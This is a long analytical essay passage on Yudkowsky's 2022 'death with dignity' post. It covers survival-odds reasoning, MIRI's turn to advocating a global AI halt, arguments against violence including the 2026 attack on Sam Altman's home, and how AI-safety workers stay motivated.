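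Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity an 80% chance of survival, while the backup would give it a 20% chance if there is no pause. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 26%. If people raise the chance of a pause to 11% but damage the backup so that it gives only a 5% chance, the overall chance falls to about 13%. The chance of a pause would have to rise to 28% to make up for the damage.

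A pessimist about alignment might put the backup's chance of success at only 1%. Giving it up completely for the same small gain would then lower humanity's overall chance from 8.9% to 8.8%, and a slightly larger gain would make the trade worthwhile. People therefore disagree about the backup mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Anyone unsure how hard it is should be reluctant to destroy the backup, because doing so risks a large loss if the optimists are right for only a small gain if they are wrong.

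### Whether the change fits the 2022 stance

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued that the problem was not mainly political, because a competitor would carry on if the careful companies stopped. MIRI's later strategy is compatible with that argument, since a halt covering every company in every country would stop that competitor too.

MIRI's new strategy is harder to reconcile with what Yudkowsky believed about people. He had said in 2021 that no plausible amount of cooperation would be enough, and he wrote in the post that people don't suddenly become more reasonable when they are scared. Two years later, MIRI reported being surprised that the public's response to the danger had been "pretty reasonable". Its new strategy depends on at least some chance that governments will cooperate on a scale he had ruled out.

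This was a small miracle in Yudkowsky's terms. MIRI noticed it, changed its plan and didn't pretend that the new plan would probably work, as the 2022 post recommends. But MIRI was not especially well prepared. The capacity Yudkowsky had most wanted was a secretive machine-learning project, which would be little use for persuading governments, and MIRI had to start building its outreach team after public opinion had begun to shift.

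Giving more weight to hopeful cases might have led MIRI to start its campaign earlier. In 2021 it could have thought that governments would probably never cooperate and still put some effort into the possibility that they would, because effort might help most there. But an earlier campaign might have achieved little before ChatGPT made the subject vivid. MIRI's change of course doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view that alignment itself is a technical problem, because even a successful halt would only give people more time to solve it.

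## Ruling out reckless and unethical acts

An international halt takes years to negotiate, and people who think everyone is about to die may wonder why they should keep to lawful means. Critics have used this against Yudkowsky, arguing that if near-certain doom leaves nothing to lose, anyone who believes in it has a licence to lie, sabotage or kill.

Expected utility seems to justify reckless or unethical acts. On Gowers's figures, even a tiny increase in humanity's chance of survival is worth millions of lives, so the harm of one lie or even one murder looks small by comparison. The usual deterrents also seem weaker, because prison, a ruined reputation or a less trusting society matter mostly to people who have a future. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo* asked when anyone would approve of violence if not to prevent human extinction.

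This calculation leaves out the ways an act can make things worse. A person who puts the chance of survival at 0.1% can still lower it. Suppose a drastic act has a 10% chance of doubling that figure and a 90% chance of halving it, by turning governments and the public against everyone who shares the actor's fears. The expected chance of survival falls to 0.065%, a loss of about a third. Only a person who puts the chance at exactly zero could dismiss this risk, and that person would have no reason to expect the act to help.

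The charge also has no bearing on whether doom is likely. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky mocks the argument that AI must be unable to kill everyone, since somebody might use the belief that it can to argue for violence. The 2022 post discusses at length the separate question of what believers should do.

### The defence in the 2022 post

The questioner in the post suggests lying to keep everyone calm, so that Yudkowsky's side can gather resources without interference. Yudkowsky's main answer is that extreme and unethical acts would not save the world. He calls himself relatively safe to be around while the world is ending, because he would commit such acts only if they would work, and he is sure they won't.

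Yudkowsky thought that people who find the case for reckless or unethical acts persuasive overlook the indirect consequences. His example was robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people immediately think of insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, the damage to their reputation and what would happen if everyone did it, and they decide against the robbery because of these consequences. Others count only the money that reaches the poor. They may still feel that robbery is wrong, but they treat their reasons as objections to judging acts by consequences. Yudkowsky advised this second group to stop calculating expected utilities and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

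The questioner objects that effective altruists already know they shouldn't rob banks. Yudkowsky replies that the people he has in mind would work out the reasons again in an unfamiliar case, and that the questioner has just failed to do so by proposing a lie with the same structure as the bank robbery. This test is hard to apply to yourself, because a person who overlooks indirect consequences probably won't notice.

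Yudkowsky then argues that even people who would give up their ethics for a large enough benefit shouldn't do so for a plan that will fail. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. The argument applies to a LessWrong reader's proposal to speed up alignment research by giving one researcher control of an electrode in the pleasure centre of another's brain. Someone asked in reply whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly have everyone die anyway.

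Yudkowsky argues that if good people lie whenever the stakes seem high enough, nobody can trust or learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate even with each other. If a miracle did offer a chance of survival, people who had lied to keep the public calm would need it to believe in the danger, and they would first have to undo their own deceptions. This argument has become more important since MIRI turned to politics, because MIRI now asks governments to take an alarming claim seriously, partly on the word of people who have studied it.

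Yudkowsky also advised against running through the streets wailing of doom. He said people who need to break down should do so in private or with a trusted friend. Otherwise, he thought, the public would associate belief in doom with people who can't control their emotions, which would leave everyone who holds that belief in a weaker position if an unexpected hope appeared.

### If an extreme act looks as if it would work

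Much of this defence depends on Yudkowsky's forecast that extreme acts fail. He concedes that there might be an argument about breaking his ethics if doing so would actually save the world, and he tells readers not to take the post as a promise to "play nice". He expects to behave well because he doesn't expect a worthwhile alternative. His claims that extreme acts fail, and that people shouldn't give up their ethics for a failure, will do little to restrain readers who think they have found an extreme act that would work.

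Pessimism may even protect against reckless acts better than moderate hope does. Someone who thinks that almost nothing can save humanity will probably not expect a crime to do it, while someone who puts the odds of survival at 30% can more easily imagine that a single act would decide the outcome.

People in either position still have reason to distrust their own judgement. Yudkowsky imagines being asked what he will do when he is desperate and some foolish scheme gives him false hope. He answers that he knows this happens to desperate people, so he will refuse without needing to find the flaw in the scheme.

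A made-up example shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose 1% of drastic schemes would help, and a desperate person finds 90% of those convincing, but also 20% of the schemes that wouldn't help. Only about 4% of the schemes that convince this person would help. Another participant in *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo* wrote that anyone who claims to have found the exceptional case is almost certainly mistaken and will probably do harm.

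The danger grows with the number of people who could act. Suppose 100 people have the same information about a harmful act, and each independently has a 2% chance of mistaking it for a helpful one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 87%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A person who is tempted to act but sees 99 equally informed people holding back has evidence that the act is a mistake.

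A commenter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an article by Yudkowsky, applied similar reasoning to near-certainty about doom. The commenter argued that people who know their estimate is far from that of most experts should be wary of extreme action, even if their estimate is still above 99% after adjusting for the disagreement. Such wariness makes most sense for irreversible acts, and it can go too far. Groups also hold back out of fear or because each member is waiting for someone else, and always following the majority would silence dissenters who are right.

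A rule without exceptions offers stronger protection. People who never lie or use violence miss the rare case in which doing so would help, but they avoid the harm they would do in the more common case where they are mistaken. Other people can also rely on them. A government has little reason to trust someone who lies whenever the stakes are high enough, especially if that person thinks the stakes are always that high.

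Some moral philosophers allow exceptions to moral rules only to prevent a catastrophe. In most of life this makes the rules almost absolute, but extinction is clearly a catastrophe, so the exception would apply where Yudkowsky's readers are most likely to misuse it. They could do so simply by being wrong about the danger or about what their act would achieve.

Yudkowsky doesn't think all unlawful force is wrong. In 2023 he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* went further and disputed that force gets its legitimacy from the state. The commenter argued that Parliament could justify using force against Charles I in the English Civil War because he had violated the country's norms, not because Parliament was part of the state. The commenter thought people with no other recourse could be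 expected to defend themselves, and did not hope that all sane people would refrain from force.

This is a serious objection to the view that only states may ever use force. It gives much less support to violence over AI, because opponents of AI development can still vote, sue, protest and lobby, and politicians have become more willing to listen to them.

### Speaking plainly to people who may panic

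The questioner also points out that some of Yudkowsky's self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around. Yudkowsky replies that he failed to teach them whatever he knows, and that with hindsight he would have warned them not to try. He accepts that some people may believe him about the danger but ignore his advice about how to behave, and do harm.

He gave two reasons for talking anyway. He had tried for some time to avoid panicking people, but that hadn't worked, and there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He also thought that if humanity survives, open discussion of the danger will be part of the reason.

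The claim that there were no plans left to disrupt stopped being true about a year later, when MIRI began to put its hopes in governments. Speaking plainly about the danger has become riskier since 2022, because a political campaign needs public sympathy and a violent supporter can damage it. There is also more reason to speak plainly, because governments won't agree to halt AI development over a danger nobody describes to them.

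### The *TIME* article

On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky spoke plainly to a much larger audience in *TIME*. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), responded to an open letter that called for AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He wrote that such a pause would be better than nothing, but that he hadn't signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and proposed too little.

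He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the big clusters of specialised chips that train AI, and track every such chip sold. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war if preventing large training runs required it.

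An interviewer asked him the next day what the article was for, since governments seemed unlikely to agree to such a treaty. Yudkowsky said he had assumed the idea had no popular support, until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. He still expected everyone to die, but he thought it would "lack dignity to not even try to say what ought to be done". This fits his technical sense of "dignity", since a proposal that governments will probably reject can still raise the odds of survival a little.

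Many readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing a reckless gamble. In the *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* discussion, David Mathers said it was time to take warnings against naive utilitarianism seriously, in which a quick calculation makes a crazy-sounding act look best. Another commenter, who put the chance of doom below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane" and thought bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal, but accepted that the plan made sense for someone who thought doom was more than 99% likely.

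Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much it would lower P(doom), not just on how high P(doom) is. Suppose strict enforcement would lower the probability of doom by ten percentage points, and a person considers nuclear war half as bad as extinction. The policy would then be worth up to 20 percentage points of added nuclear risk, whether doom started at 20% or at 99%. A successful halt could be worth more to a pessimist, who has more risk to remove. But someone who expects the halt to fail should reject the gamble even if they are nearly certain of doom. The commenter who called the plan insane also predicted, in the same comment, that enforcing the ban would kill people sooner and more surely than AGI would, so they seem to have disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger of war as well as about AI.

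Other readers worried that the article would put people off. To test this, one reader showed it to four friends who had no connection with effective altruism or AI. One thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically until the right safety measures were in place. Another also favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought. The reader acknowledged the sample was unrepresentative, but these responses are milder than many from people who already knew Yudkowsky's views.

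Yudkowsky's defenders replied that enforcing a treaty is different from private violence. One commenter supported the policy but warned that accepting the need for treaties "with teeth" did not justify other extreme ideas, and referred readers to the 2022 post. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was proposing more than treaty enforcement, because his proposal also allowed attacks on countries that had never signed.

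A third commenter compared this with the treaty against biological weapons. A country that refused to sign and flagrantly developed such weapons might eventually face military action too, though other countries would probably try diplomacy and sanctions first. Someone else mentioned Israel's air strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would follow a strike on China or Russia.

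*Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces Yudkowsky's replies to his critics. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that honest writers should admit this. He thinks restrictive housing rules are wrong but doesn't endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them. He denied having proposed a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk that a country might respond to a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. He wanted governments to announce in advance what they would do, because he blamed the start of both world wars on a lack of clarity about such intentions. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary.

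In 2026 he added that lawful force should be predictable, avoidable, and come from a short list of known sources. People who know the tax laws can pay and stay out of prison. Similarly, a government that received a clear warning could close its data centre before anyone attacked it.

These replies answer the accusation that Yudkowsky was encouraging individuals to attack AI companies. Some coverage had blurred the difference between such attacks and government action. Futurism, for instance, described his solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary". But even a predictable strike ordered by governments could start a nuclear war. His defence of taking that risk depends on his forecast that everyone will die otherwise, and on the hope that a halt would prevent it.

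One commenter on Yudkowsky's replies concluded that he had not advocated violence but was "dancing fairly close to the line". The commenter thought violence usually works worse than peaceful protest, but that it might be rational for someone who expected a very sudden leap in AI ability and thought doom likely, a conclusion Yudkowsky denies.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack and say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), the state charges include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. The federal charges involve explosives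 and an unregistered firearm.

In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and denied that he wanted to harm anyone. She called the case "a property crime, at best", as quoted in Gold's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail* (2026). The case had not reached trial by July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

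Two days after the attack, someone in a car appeared to fire a gun at the same house. Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. The authorities attributed only the first incident to hatred of AI, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*.

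The evidence points to a fear of extinction as the motive for the first attack. Police say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document he had written, which warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and called for killing AI executives and their investors. The part that any particular writer or organisation played is less clear. About two years earlier, he had joined the public online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and he posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that it was unclear what content or events had led him from online discussion to violence. These reports do not establish a link to the 2022 post or to Yudkowsky's other work.

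Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, also condemned it and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley nevertheless accused AI's critics of inspiring violence. One person it quoted thought it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. This person wanted preventing radicalisation to be "an active, ongoing effort". Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

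Yudkowsky responded three days after the attack with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which repeats his 2022 argument with more detail about the industry. He argued that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have used. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, so a ban has to work everywhere. He compared violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which wouldn't work even if the diagnosis were certain.

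A commenter objected that the attacker would not accept this comparison. Nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, but the attacker may have thought that Altman was helping to cause the race and that removing him would gain time. The objection is fair, particularly since Yudkowsky thinks it is better for the world to end in a year than immediately. If even a short delay has value, then to argue against violence he also has to show that its harm outweighs the benefit of the delay.

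He argued that movements committed to nonviolence succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police, and that the attack on Altman had hurt his own cause. He noted that some supporters of faster AI development had been taunting people like him to become violent. He argued that they would be afraid of violence if they thought it would slow AI down. The taunts show only what those people expect, but they give anyone who wants to slow AI down reason to be suspicious of the advice.

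The research on protest is less decisive than Yudkowsky suggests. A commenter who had reviewed it was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Another distrusted the studies because groups that succeed through violence can intimidate people into not calling them violent, and because researchers are reluctant to publish papers in favour of violence. Others argued over whether older revolutions are relevant to modern states with functioning police. But weak evidence that violence backfires is not evidence that it helps, and someone with a peaceful alternative would need a good reason to think violence works better.

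Yudkowsky accepted that leaders who warn of extinction have some responsibility to ask their supporters to behave well, and said that they do ask this. He didn't think anyone could expect them to succeed every time, since some people in any large population are mentally ill. He thought that if a society stopped discussing a threat to everyone's life because a disturbed listener might turn violent, it would give that listener control over what everyone else can say.

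That is a good argument against silence, but writers can speak plainly and still be careful about how they do it. The 2022 post put its case against extreme acts alongside its forecast of doom, so a frightened reader would find both. A short quotation from the post, or a headline about certain extinction, reaches many more people but leaves that case out.

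## Staying motivated when failure is likely

Yudkowsky hoped that an achievable goal would keep people working, and told them not to "invest all your emotion in a reward you probably won't get". Many readers replied that the new goal itself discouraged them.

A commenter called AI_WAIFU began, "Fuck. That. Noise." Whatever the odds, AI_WAIFU would find it hard to describe the work as helping humanity die with dignity, because emotionally that amounted to giving up. AI_WAIFU wanted a wonderful future, with a volcano lair and catgirls, and did not expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity. If humanity survived, AI_WAIFU also did not want to look back on a time when the goal had been to die well.

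This complaint doesn't depend on whether Yudkowsky's forecast is right. People can accept his odds and still deny that they will work harder if they set a less ambitious goal to match.

Vaniver, another commenter, answered with the case of someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. The evidence gradually turns against the project, but the stakes seem too high to consider stopping. Vaniver thought this person had overestimated how much they could control and would do better to work on something like flying cars. The comparison is imperfect because flying cars are useful even if nobody ever travels in time, whereas a slightly higher chance of survival matters only because humanity might survive. People who have given up hope of survival may therefore have little motivation to work for a small improvement in the odds.

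### How readers said the post affected them

The post drew more than 540 comments. One reader wrote that it had brought them to tears. Another found it extremely depressing, wondered whether to live purely for pleasure from then on, and said that nobody was interested in working on "dying with dignity", to which someone replied that they were. A third reader had heard from three people who lost most of a day or more trying to put the post out of their minds.

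Other readers felt calmer. One compared giving up the pretence that everything would work out to "falling out of an illusion and noticing your feet on the ground", and found it easier to be creative in that state. The same reader also recognised an "ineffective doomerism", in which people stay inside the illusion and only change its ending from survival to death.

Some readers decided to work on alignment. One said that the post and a technical report on alignment had shown them that nobody knew what to do and that they couldn't expect the experts to save the world. They planned to spend four days finding out whether they could make any progress, and expected to continue as a hobby because they knew of no suitable organisations in Europe. Another said the same experience had led them to reorient their life "somewhat radically".

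A year later, one commenter said they would not be surprised if most people who had entered the field since April 2022 had done so mainly because of the post. Another, Ryan Greenblatt, thought this was quite unlikely. A third wasn't sure it was most, but said newcomers cited the post more often than any other.

These reports show that the post discouraged some people and motivated others, but not which group was larger. People with strong reactions are more likely to comment. Newcomers to the field are also a poor sample, since anyone who read the post and gave up would not be among them. Some newcomers might have joined anyway, because ChatGPT came out the same year and brought the subject much more attention.

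The reports also mix the effect of Yudkowsky's forecast with the effect of his talk of dignity. A newcomer who says "I did not realize how dire the situation looked" is reacting to the forecast, and might have reacted the same way if Yudkowsky had never mentioned dignity. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give people the same forecast with different framings and track how much useful work they did. No published study appears to have done this.

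### Playing to your outs

Ladish's alternative phrase, "play to your outs", comes from *Magic: The Gathering*, a game in which players draw cards from shuffled decks. A player who is far behind does better to work out which cards could still let them win, or which cards the opponent might fail to draw, and to plan for one of those cases even if it is unlikely. If they only try to limit the damage, they will usually still lose.

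Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one of two copies of a particular card, and 40 cards remain in the deck. The chance of drawing one is 5%, but the player should still use everything they have to prepare a position in which that card wins.

Ladish thought this strategy differed from Yudkowsky's only in its connotations. When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The phrase made him think of a peaceful patient who has stopped fighting, whereas a player looking for outs is careful and still engaged. He also wanted to keep hope as a motive. Imagining a glorious future helped him get up in the morning, and he didn't think he had to believe it was likely.

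Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, but much less sure that his own phrase would suit people in general. His worry about the field came partly from a conversation with a leading alignment researcher, who said their motivation had suffered because Yudkowsky constantly said that all plans will fail. Ladish didn't know how common this was. He thought Yudkowsky was very good at finding flaws in plans and that the field needed this, but that people also had to want to produce plans for him to criticise.

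Several commenters doubted that "dignity" and "playing to your outs" would lead people to do the same things. One thought that "dignity" suggests caution, while "playing to your outs" suggests abandoning it, as card players often do once they know their outs. Another imagined a hundred people without shared leadership, each pursuing a different out and getting in the others' way. A third compared the most promising work to tidying a program's code when nobody knows where the bugs are. Tidy code helps with whichever bug turns up, but people wouldn't think of it as an out.

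The card game also leaves out everything a person might value besides winning. An American football team that is 30 points behind in an ordinary game will often rest its best players for later games, but it has more reason to keep trying in a knockout game. Someone who looks only for the best available out won't consider whether it improves the odds enough to be worth the sacrifice. One of Ladish's critics argued that an action that improves humanity's chances by 2% might justify a lot of pain, while one that improves them by 0.02% might not.

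These objections show that rewording a strategy can change what people do, even if the strategy stays the same. They count less against Ladish, who said that playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them. He listed searches for alignment methods, exceptionally talented researchers, and policies that would gain time or slow the race.

### Telling an out from a comfortable assumption

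The more serious worry is that people will call something an out because they want it to be one. Ladish accepted that his framing carried this risk. He answered that people have to find real outs before they can play to them, and that anyone who has none should look for some rather than treat the nearest thing to an out as a real one.

Ladish also distinguished convenient improbabilities from things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thought it was legitimate to work on one of them even if the others would probably fail.

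This need not involve wishful thinking. Suppose survival requires three independent things, each with a 20% chance, so that humanity's overall chance is 0.8%. A researcher who raises one of them to 40% doubles the overall chance to 1.6%, a gain of about one bit, and can still truthfully say that humanity will probably fail. A researcher who did the same work but assumed that the other two things would happen would wrongly claim to have raised humanity's chance of survival from 20% to 40%.

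The test is weaker than it looks, because people can also deceive themselves about what is necessary. Researchers who have spent years on one method may believe that every successful plan must include it. A better check is to ask whether someone with a rival plan would agree. People who disagree about nearly everything else might agree that somebody has to be able to tell whether an AI is deceiving its operators, but they are much less likely to agree that one team's technique will do it.

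The card player in the example can count two winning cards among 40, but nobody can count humanity's outs this way. One commenter urged people to remember that what looks like an out may not be one, and that the outs they know of may be a small fraction of those that exist. Overlooking outs can do more damage than imagining them, because a person who sees only one may take a risk that ruins several others.

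Ladish replied that finding outs is hard, but no harder than finding ways to add dignity. He admitted he didn't know of any outs at the time. He was working on things he thought an out might require, while hoping somebody would find one.

People can write down how likely they think their out is and what evidence would make them abandon it. If that estimate never falls, whatever happens, the out is probably a comfortable assumption. They can also ask what their work would be worth if the out failed. The idea is still in use. An August 2026 FAQ that links to Ladish's post includes the question of whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in having children, to help. Anyone who hopes that a more capable generation will solve alignment needs a good answer, because those children would have to grow up first.

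### Different framings for different people

Bensinger liked both Yudkowsky's original post and AI_WAIFU's reply, and thought they protected people from different mistakes. Yudkowsky was trying to keep people from losing touch with reality, which may happen when they refuse to accept defeat. AI_WAIFU was trying to prevent the loss of motivation that may come from working only for a better death. Because people vary so much, Bensinger was sceptical of general advice and suggested that people try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

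He helped explain and defend the post, but he didn't recommend the dignity framing to everyone doing good work for the long-term future. This suggests that Yudkowsky's critics could reject his emotional advice without rejecting much else.

Bensinger's advice is sensible given how little evidence there is, but "what works" is hard to judge for yourself. Most people notice whether they feel motivated sooner than they notice that they have stopped looking for flaws in their plan, and a framing that makes them feel better may do so by hiding those flaws. One commenter suspected that some of the praise for Ladish's post came from relief at reading something less depressing than "die with dignity", whether or not the post directed readers' work usefully. People who follow Bensinger's advice therefore need to check their judgement as well as their motivation, perhaps with the help of a blunt colleague.

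People can also take different attitudes at different times. One commenter went through something like mourning and acceptance, mainly in October 2017, and thought it had been important, but didn't want to feel that way from hour to hour while working. The commenter expected that many people who had absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings would do better daily work by thinking about outs, the ways things could still go well.

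### Whether mood should follow the facts

Soares has advised people to "detach the grim-o-meter", meaning they shouldn't tie their mood to the state of the world. Ladish said he had done this because his grim-o-meter wasn't helping him. Bensinger contrasted Soares's advice with the advice to feel emotions that match reality. He thought each was good advice for some people in some situations, but that people could take either too far, especially if they didn't know about the other.

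The case for detachment is strongest when the bad news doesn't change. A person whose mood follows P(doom), and who puts it at 95%, will feel terrible every day, even when their work goes well. They learn nothing new from that feeling about the danger or about what to do next. They can use the estimate to choose a project, then ignore it while they work.

Detachment can also become a way of avoiding the subject. One commenter wondered whether "playing to your outs" involved subtle denial and a refusal to feel what the forecast implied. Another argued that people should face the likelihood of death early, while AGI is still easy to ignore. If humanity survives through a last-minute miracle, people in key positions will need to think clearly, and they may be unable to if they are panicking for the first time. This argument for grieving early fits Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a miracle,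 but the commenter acknowledged that it was a guess about psychology.

Some people can't choose how they feel about likely failure. One reader of the 2022 post reminded others that facing reality doesn't require them to feel awful, and that they should try to feel awful only when it helps. Another answered that they couldn't turn the feeling off and were going out drinking. They were told that, in that case, feeling awful while living in reality was their best available option, but that drinking until the end of the world probably wasn't. Advice to detach is of little use to people who can't, and they may also blame themselves for failing.

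Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular solstice (a non-religious gathering with songs and speeches), also refers to the post. Speyer starts with the familiar accusation that people who worry about AI are multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. He replies that the major advocates of AI safety never argued that way. But he says that if humanity's odds of survival become tiny, the same objection applies to hope, because people would then be multiplying a tiny chance of survival by an enormously good future.

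Speyer objects to an argument he considers for forcing himself to be optimistic, that there is nothing to lose, because people could lose their last chance to enjoy themselves and their commitment to truth. He also doubts that the odds of survival are so low, since so much is unknown. The odds according to a person's best model may be much lower than their overall estimate, which has to allow for the model being wrong.

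Speyer then separates odds that are negligible from odds that only feel negligible. Computers round a number to zero when it is too small to store, which programmers call underflow, and he thinks people's emotions can do something similar. He puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million, and still thinks it is worth wearing a seatbelt. A 0.1% chance of survival feels like zero to many people, but it is a hundred thousand times larger than the chance of that crash.

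Yudkowsky meant his unit to solve this problem. One of Ladish's commenters suggested that people may find it easier to care about removing a zero from a very small probability than about the tiny increase that results. Speyer told his audience that he didn't know how far he accepted the framing or how seriously Yudkowsky meant it, and he offered it only as "an option".

### Burnout and the pace of work

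People can also lose motivation by working too hard. Yudkowsky worked hardest when humanity's survival looked about 50% likely, and he "borrowed against" his future and burned himself out to some degree. He didn't regret this, because he had done it deliberately and had never meant to keep up that pace forever. By 2022 he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard.

Whether such a sprint is worthwhile depends on how much work is lost later. Suppose someone does 30% more work than usual for two years, then half as much as usual for the next four. They gain 0.6 years of work and lose two, so the early work must be more than three times as valuable as the later work to justify the sprint. If each year of work adds the same number of bits, work done at 50% odds is about 25 times as valuable as work done at 1% or 99%, which is more than enough. But it is only 2.8 times as valuable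 as work done at 10% or 90%, which is too little to make up for the lost work.

A person who sprints is betting that the important period is now, which is risky for anyone who also expects surprises. People who want to be ready for a miracle therefore have a reason to keep some energy in reserve. MIRI's best political opportunities came after 2022, when Yudkowsky was already tired, and he could not have known in advance that they would come.

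Yudkowsky's reason for easing off doesn't quite fit his definition of dignity. He wrote that he had already earned a lot of dignity and could be a little kind to himself. But if dignity is a contribution to the odds of survival, past contributions don't make the next one less valuable, and he said himself that fighting a little longer adds a little more. Any limit on how much a person should work has to come from outside the definition, such as from the need to stay capable of working or the value of a person's own life.

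Some readers thought the second reason could justify stopping. One argued that it isn't dignified to keep doing something you believe is futile, and that people should get what else they can from the time left. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought she might have given up alignment research if she had shared Yudkowsky's apparent estimate of the odds, because she wouldn't sacrifice a large part of the present for an astronomically small improvement in the future. Her own estimate was considerably higher. For people who reason like this, losing motivation may be a reasonable response to very low odds, and a change of wording shouldn't restore it.

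Bensinger replied that realistic odds were nowhere near low enough to justify giving up, given how much was at stake. But he denied that the stakes required people to neglect their happiness or their friends. Neglecting them would lead to burnout and poor cooperation, so it would be a bad strategy even for someone who cared only about the long-term future. He suggested that people working on a project that looks hopeless might need more holidays.

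The reader who had been in tears wanted the community to offer guidance on mental health, and guessed that the subject badly affected between 10% and 40% of AI researchers. A climate activist replied that their movement had faced a similar problem. Some members had become so depressed, even suicidal, that they could no longer act, and organisers came to see this as one of the main threats to their work. They responded with training, events and teams devoted to the problem, and the activist said burnout had fallen.

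They also asked members which activities had drained or energized them, and how their work would have to change for them to continue for another ten years. The activist reported that people didn't need optimism to find the kind of hope that makes them act. This is one person's account of a different cause, but the questions are practical, and people can answer them without settling on a P(doom) or choosing a slogan.

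## Deciding how much responsibility to take

People who want to pace themselves also have to decide how much responsibility to take for the problem. Under the 2022 proposal, they need only raise humanity's odds of survival. Yudkowsky had earlier described a more demanding standard in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that he finished in 2015 and wrote partly to teach careful reasoning. Its hero calls the standard "heroic responsibility".

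### What the novel's hero demands

In chapter 75, Harry and Hermione argue about how to deal with bullies at their school. Hermione says the responsible thing would have been to tell Professor McGonagall, a senior teacher, and let her handle it. Harry answers that this is only what someone "playing the role of a responsible girl" would do. He says that if the bullies beat up another girl afterwards, having reported them won't excuse Hermione, because her job isn't finished until the girls are permanently safe. He also rejects following the rules and someone else being in charge as excuses, and says that "even trying your best isn't an excuse".

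*Heroic Responsibility*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, defines the term as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of that responsibility onto others. People may still delegate some of the work, but they have to check that it gets done.

Harry also says that whatever happens is "always your fault", which can't be literally true of everyone at once. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quotes a reader, PlacidPlatypus, who thought that it didn't matter whose fault a problem was and that responsibility describes what you are willing to do about it.

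A LessWrong commenter made a similar distinction using the Shapley value, a formula for dividing credit for a joint result. Each contributor's share is the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. When two teams are both needed to gain one bit, whichever joins second adds the whole bit, so each gets half a bit of credit. Each team can still reasonably work as though the whole bit depends on it.

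The LessWrong writer John Wentworth wrote a post using the example of a car dealership's owner, who has to make sure that somebody deals with a customer's complaint when the sales, legal and repair departments keep passing it around. In 2025, one reader asked whether they were supposed to take responsibility for all the countless problems in the world that nobody is going to solve. Others replied that people choose which problems to take on, and are then responsible for every part of those.

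Several commenters thought this was just an owner's ordinary responsibility. They preferred examples of people who had no such duty. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s, noticed that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and brought back rubber. Nobody had asked him to find out why, but he did, and then campaigned against the forced labour he discovered.

### How it differs from the 2022 stance

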